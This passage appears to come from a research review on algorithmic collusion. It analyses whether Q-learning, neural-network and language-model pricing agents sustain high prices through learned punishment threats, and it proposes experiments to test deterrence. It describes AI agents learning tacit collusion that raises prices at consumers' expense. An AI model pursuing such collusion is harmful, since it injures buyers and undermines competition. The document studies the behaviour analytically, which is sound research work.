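Whether the rule makes defection unprofitable depends on the game's payoffs and the discount factor. Under the rule, a defection is followed by one round of mutual defection, so defecting is unprofitable only if the discount factor exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the loss in that round. The equilibrium condition that den Boer and colleagues derive reduces to this one when agents no longer experiment.

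| Game | Gain from one defection | Loss in a round of mutual defection | Defecting is unprofitable if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Kasberger and colleagues, 32 each for cooperating | 18 | 7 | Never |
| Kasberger and colleagues, 40 each for cooperating | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Kasberger and colleagues, 48 each for cooperating | 2 | 23 | 0.09 |
| Den Boer and colleagues, two prices | 0.030 | 0.115 | 0.27 |
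| Werner, two firms | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |

Werner used a discount factor of 0.95, so the rule makes deviating unprofitable in that market. Across all the rules that the two-firm agents learned, deviating was unprofitable in 81.4 per cent of runs. The average price was 3.975, close to the maximum of 4, so prices probably also stayed high in most of the runs where a cut would have been profitable.

### The best response to a frozen partner

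Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same gap in their 1,024 pairs: a one-period price cut loses money in 92 per cent of them, but a better plan usually pays. To find the best course of action against a frozen partner, they treated the partner's table as part of the environment. Each of the 225 states *s* then has a value *V*(*s*), the most that the agent can earn from there on:

*V*(*s*) = max over *p* of [π(*p*, *r*(*s*)) + δ *V*(*p*, *r*(*s*))].

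Here *r*(*s*) is the price the partner's table gives in state *s*, π is the agent's profit for the period, and the two prices *p* and *r*(*s*) make up the next state. Solving the 225 equations together gives the exact best response, which accounts for any benefit from anticipating the partner's reaction.

On average, the best response earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent's existing policy, and the largest gain was 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

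Some of this gain must usually come from the partner. In a pair that charges 1.78, each firm earns 0.323 a period, and 17.5 per cent more would be 0.380. Two firms can earn at most 0.675 between them, so the partner would be left with 0.295 or less. The agents have therefore missed a chance to gain partly at their partner's expense, not just a chance to raise their joint profit.

The one-period test gives a different answer because the agent follows its own table again after the cut, as grim did after its forced defection. A check by Calvano and colleagues has a similar limit. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, about half of the sessions in that study were in equilibrium along the path of play, and agents lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not choosing the best price there. They read this measure as the effect of changing one price and then returning to the agent's existing policy.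 If no single price change is profitable in any state, no sequence of changes is profitable either. But if only the states on the path are checked, a plan that changes several prices in a row may still be profitable.

Longer training may reduce the problem. In the five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their policies stopped changing, the one-period cut always lost money, and the best response gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

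A real rival would also struggle to find the best response, because calculating it requires the partner's complete table. A firm without the table would have to learn the partner's responses by experimenting at its own expense. Every deviation that such a firm is likely to try might therefore be unprofitable once punished, even though a firm that could read the table would find a profitable one.

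### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Even a price cut that brings a drop, a return and a loss for the deviator doesn't show that two policies are in equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues prove this with two firms that can each charge a high or a low price:

| Policy | Both charged high | Only the rival charged low | Only the firm itself charged low | Both charged low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
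| Firm 1 | High | High | Low | High |
| Firm 2 | High | Low | High | High |

Suppose an experimenter forces firm 1 to charge the low price once. Both firms charge it in the next period, and then both return to the high price. Firm 1 earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.3375 in each period, so it loses overall if the discount factor is above about 0.265. But firm 1 never responds when only firm 2 charges the low price, so firm 2 could charge it for ever and earn 0.368 a period, 9 per cent more than by cooperating.

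The example shows that the price pattern does not establish a collusive equilibrium. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one firm's policy holds a threat, because firm 2 does punish firm 1, and at a discount factor of 0.95 firm 1 can do no better than cooperate. This does not mean that firm 1 also holds a threat. Testing a forced price cut by firm 2 as well would show that it does not, because firm 1 would keep its price high.

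### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, Calvano and his co-authors defend the view that their agents collude. They call high prices spurious if agents keep them only because they don't recognise the gain from deviating, which can happen when the agents start with overly optimistic estimates. They classify the collusion learned in their 2020 experiments as genuine because of how the agents respond to forced price cuts and because the results depend on the discount factor.

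The second reason is somewhat persuasive. Punishment comes after the gain from deviating, so it should matter more to an agent that gives more weight to later profits. If high prices depend on that weight, the agents may be responding to the prospect of punishment.

However, changing the discount factor also changes how well the agents learn. Den Boer and colleagues found that in their two-price game, the share of runs ending in an equilibrium with punishment fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, where punishment should be most effective. They suggest that exploration ends before the agents' estimates can grow as large as they need to.

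An agent can also show restraint without valuing future profits. Tran and Yu trained Q-learning agents in their trading market, where smaller orders raise joint profits. Agents that valued later profits moved 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level. Their rivals never reacted to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. Agents that valued only current profit traded even less than a cartel would. Tran and Yu attribute this to a learning bias. Random orders from other traders sometimes made a large order look unprofitable, and the agent then stopped placing it. The bias disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the agent's estimates for orders it had not placed.

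Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that deterrence in the pricing game is incomplete, because the collusion is genuine against a one-period price cut but spurious against the best response. This seems right about which deviations are profitable. But a punishment that fails against the best response could still have taught the partner to cooperate, if the partner only tried simpler deviations.

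### Deleting the punishments

If two frozen grim policies are cooperating, we can change every D in one policy's table to C without affecting their behavior, because play never reaches those entries. Similarly, when a pair of pricing policies has settled on constant prices, each uses only one of the 225 entries in its table, and we could rewrite the other 224 without changing either price.

An unused punishment in one frozen table therefore cannot keep another frozen table cooperating. It can explain the partner's cooperation only if the partner experienced it while learning or predicts it before choosing, as a person or a program that plans ahead can. A threat can work on a planner even if no one ever carries it out, but the planner must have some reason to expect the punishment.

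In Werner's experiments, a punishment large enough to make undercutting unprofitable did little to raise prices when people had to discover it. In 32 markets, one person competed with a frozen algorithm that played win-stay, lose-shift. Undercutting the algorithm once gained the person 60 but lost them 90 in the next round, so they could do no better than cooperate. Yet the average price was 2.61, close to the 2.48 in markets with two people and far below the 3.97 in markets with two algorithms. Participants did not know the algorithm's rule, and the longest game lasted 25 rounds.

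There is some evidence that punishment matters while Q-learning agents are training. For their two-price game, den Boer and colleagues calculated how low the rate of random experimentation must be for each kind of equilibrium to exist. With a discount factor of 0.95, grim is a best response to itself only when agents choose at random less than 51.5 per cent of the time, and the limit for win-stay, lose-shift is 29.2 per cent. Experimentation fell below these limits after 6,633 and 12,308 periods respectively. Across 1,000 training runs, the number of grim pairs started to rise at about period 6,633, and there were almost no win-stay, lose-shift pairs before period 12,308.

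This timing suggests that agents settle into these policies only once the punishment makes cooperation worthwhile. This explanation does not account for the high prices in runs that ended without an equilibrium. Chance also matters, because agents that normally defect discover mutual cooperation only if both try it in the same period. The probability of this is 2.1 per cent in period 12,308 and less than 0.01 per cent by period 40,000. Some pairs may therefore never try cooperation at the same time and keep defecting.

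### Beliefs that play never tests

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest interpreting their trained pairs as being in a self-confirming equilibrium, but they have not proved this interpretation. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen after a deviation, since nobody deviates.

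For example, suppose two players always cooperate, and each believes that the other plays grim. With a discount factor of 0.95, each expects 60 from cooperating and 24 from defecting for ever, so both cooperate and never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs. But either could earn 100 by defecting for ever, because the other would keep cooperating. This is not deterrence as defined here, which requires a punishment that the other player would impose.

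A Q-learning agent has estimates instead of beliefs. In a pair that charges 1.78, the best one-period price cut gains 0.032. The agent therefore keeps its usual price only if it estimates that discounted profit from the next period on will be at least 0.034 lower after a cut. It may have learned this from a rival that retaliated, but it may also have tried the cut while the rival was pricing at random, or lowered its own price afterwards, as Courthoud's agents did. The rival's retaliation explains the agent's restraint only in the first case.

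The estimate may be correct, since a one-period cut usually does lose money. But the agent has no experience of a better plan and little chance of getting any. In the standard set-up of Calvano and colleagues, the probability of a random choice in period *t* is exp(−0.000004*t*). After 2 million periods, the agent chooses at random about once in 3,000 periods and picks any particular price at random about once in 45,000. If a profitable plan required three particular departures in a row, the agent would make them by chance about once in 90 trillion periods.

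### Agents trained to be deterred

Tran and Yu's experiments with the copying rival provide the clearest evidence that punishment can teach an agent to cooperate. Agents whose training counted later profits learned to keep their prices high against this rival, while agents whose training counted only current profit undercut it until prices fell to about the Nash level.

The demand formula shows why. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 0.3375 a period. An agent that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.412 in that period and 0.200 in the next if it returns to the monopoly price while the rival copies the cut. An agent that counts only current profit prefers to cut, because 0.412 is more than 0.3375. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Tran and Yu used in training, the two-period totals are 0.592 for cutting and 0.641 for keeping the price high, so a far-sighted agent learns not to cut. The rival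 behaves the same way in both cases, but the agents cooperate only when its response counts towards their reward.

Two copies of the far-sighted agent also keep their prices high when paired with each other, although neither would punish a cut. The copying rival's punishments deterred price cuts during training, which explains how the agents came to charge high prices, but the agents do not now deter each other.

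This result held in all three runs with Qwen3-0.6B, but in two further runs, with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, the copies did not keep a high price. So training against a punisher does not always produce an agent that continues to cooperate without one.

### Deviations that become rare

If punishment teaches agents to cooperate, we might expect deviations to become rarer during training once agents start punishing them. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, looked for this in a trading game. Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both agents, and part of the drop lasts only for that period while the rest is permanent. Each agent would like to sell before the other has pushed the price down, but both do better if both sell slowly.

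Ten pairs of neural networks trained for 40,000 episodes, each a complete ten-period sale. Each network could see past prices and its own past trades, but not its rival's. All ten pairs ended up with lower selling costs than in the Nash equilibrium, though higher than if both networks had sold ten units in every period.

To find a profitable deviation, Koulouris and Campajola trained new agents against a rival that followed the pairs' average selling schedule whatever happened. In all ten runs, the new agent found a cheaper schedule. They then averaged these cheaper schedules and made one agent in each original pair place the first trade of that average. The other agent responded by selling faster from the second period. In every pair, whichever agent deviated, this response cost the deviator more than it had gained.

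The response was more than ordinary self-interest, because Koulouris and Campajola found nearby schedules that would have earned the responding agent more while hurting the deviator less. But the deviator returned to its own policy after the first trade, so the test has the same limit as one that uses a one-period price cut. A new agent trained against the frozen, responsive policy might find a longer plan that is profitable.

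Koulouris and Campajola also counted how often first trades close to the tested deviation had occurred during training. These trades, and the cases where the other agent followed with extra selling, became more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined. They describe this as consistent with deterrence becoming established.

The rise and fall could also come from the way the agents experiment. Random variation in their trades shrank steadily over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose an agent's usual first trade stays the same, and the tested deviation lies at a distance *x* from it. If the random variation is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the frequency of trades very close to the deviation is proportional to

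(1/*s*) exp(−*x*²/2*s*²).

A deviation is rare when *s* is large, because the trades are widely scattered, and rare again when *s* is small, because almost all of them are close to the usual trade. It is most common when *s* equals *x*. As variation steadily shrinks, a deviation can therefore become more common and then rarer, even if the agents learn nothing from punishment.

The new agents trained against the fixed schedule are better evidence. They had the same design and the same programme of experimentation as the original agents, but their rival could not respond, and they learned to deviate. This suggests that the rival's behaviour kept the original agents from deviating. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because the original rivals were also learning throughout, whereas the fixed schedule never changed.

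### Removing the threat

A more decisive experiment would start with a trained pair, remove one agent's threat and let the other agent keep learning. For two Q-learning agents that have settled on constant prices, it could work as follows:

1. Freeze agent A and copy its table. In the copy, rewrite the 14 entries for states in which A charged its usual price and B did not, so that A always keeps its usual price.
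2. Let B resume learning from its present estimates, with some random experimentation. In one set of runs it faces the original table, and in another the altered copy.
3. Compare how often B abandons its usual price in the two sets.

The altered copy charges the same prices as the original until B deviates, so B's environment differs only in whether a deviation brings a response.

| B against the original table | B against the altered copy | Most likely explanation |
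|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | Stops cooperating | The threat sustains B's cooperation |
| Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating | Something else sustains it, or B has tried too few deviations |
| Stops cooperating | Stops cooperating | The punishment is too weak against deviations that B can find |
| Stops cooperating | Keeps cooperating | Price wars set off by B's experiments break up the cooperation |

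The second row shows why the experimenter has to count B's attempts. Take an agent in the prisoner's dilemma that observes only its partner's last move and has trained against grim, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15. After its partner cooperates, it correctly estimates that cooperating is worth 60 and defecting 24. Now replace grim with a partner that always cooperates. The agent's first defection earns 5 and brings no retaliation, which changes the estimate for defecting to

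0.85 × 24 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.95 × 60) = 29.7.

The estimate rises with each further defection and passes 60 on the nineteenth. If the agent chooses at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it defects by chance about once in 200 rounds, so it would take about 3,800 rounds to stop cooperating. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would probably conclude, wrongly, that the threat had made no difference. If the agent never chose at random, it would never stop cooperating.

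A companion experiment would leave the threat in place but sometimes force B to follow its best response to A's original table, and let B learn from the results as if it had chosen those prices itself. If B then adopted that response, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would be right that B had cooperated because it never tried the profitable deviation. Tran and Yu's experiments with the cheater show how much experience can matter. Q-learning agents discovered the price war that stops the cheating in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

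Koulouris and Campajola describe a method by Sivachandran and Paleja that combines both changes. It penalises agents for changing their behaviour in response to past play, and also trains them on artificial examples of deviations that went unpunished. Collusive outcomes became less common, and retaliation against forced deviations became weaker. Because the changes were combined, we can't tell from this result whether the agents cooperated less because the threat was weaker or because they had seen deviations succeed.

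The experiment would be simpler with Tran and Yu's far-sighted agents. A frozen copy of such an agent already ignores a 10 per cent price cut, so there is no threat to remove. An experimenter could continue training one agent against the frozen agent and another against the copying rival. If only the first began to undercut, its earlier restraint would have depended on continued punishment. If neither did, the experimenter would need to check how often each had tried a cut.

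When a partner plans ahead, the experimenter would need to vary what A would do separately from what the partner is told about it, because a partner that is not told of a change to A's table may go on expecting a punishment that no longer exists. If the partner began to undercut as soon as it was told that A would not respond, before it had tried any deviation, then the expectation of punishment had been sustaining its cooperation.
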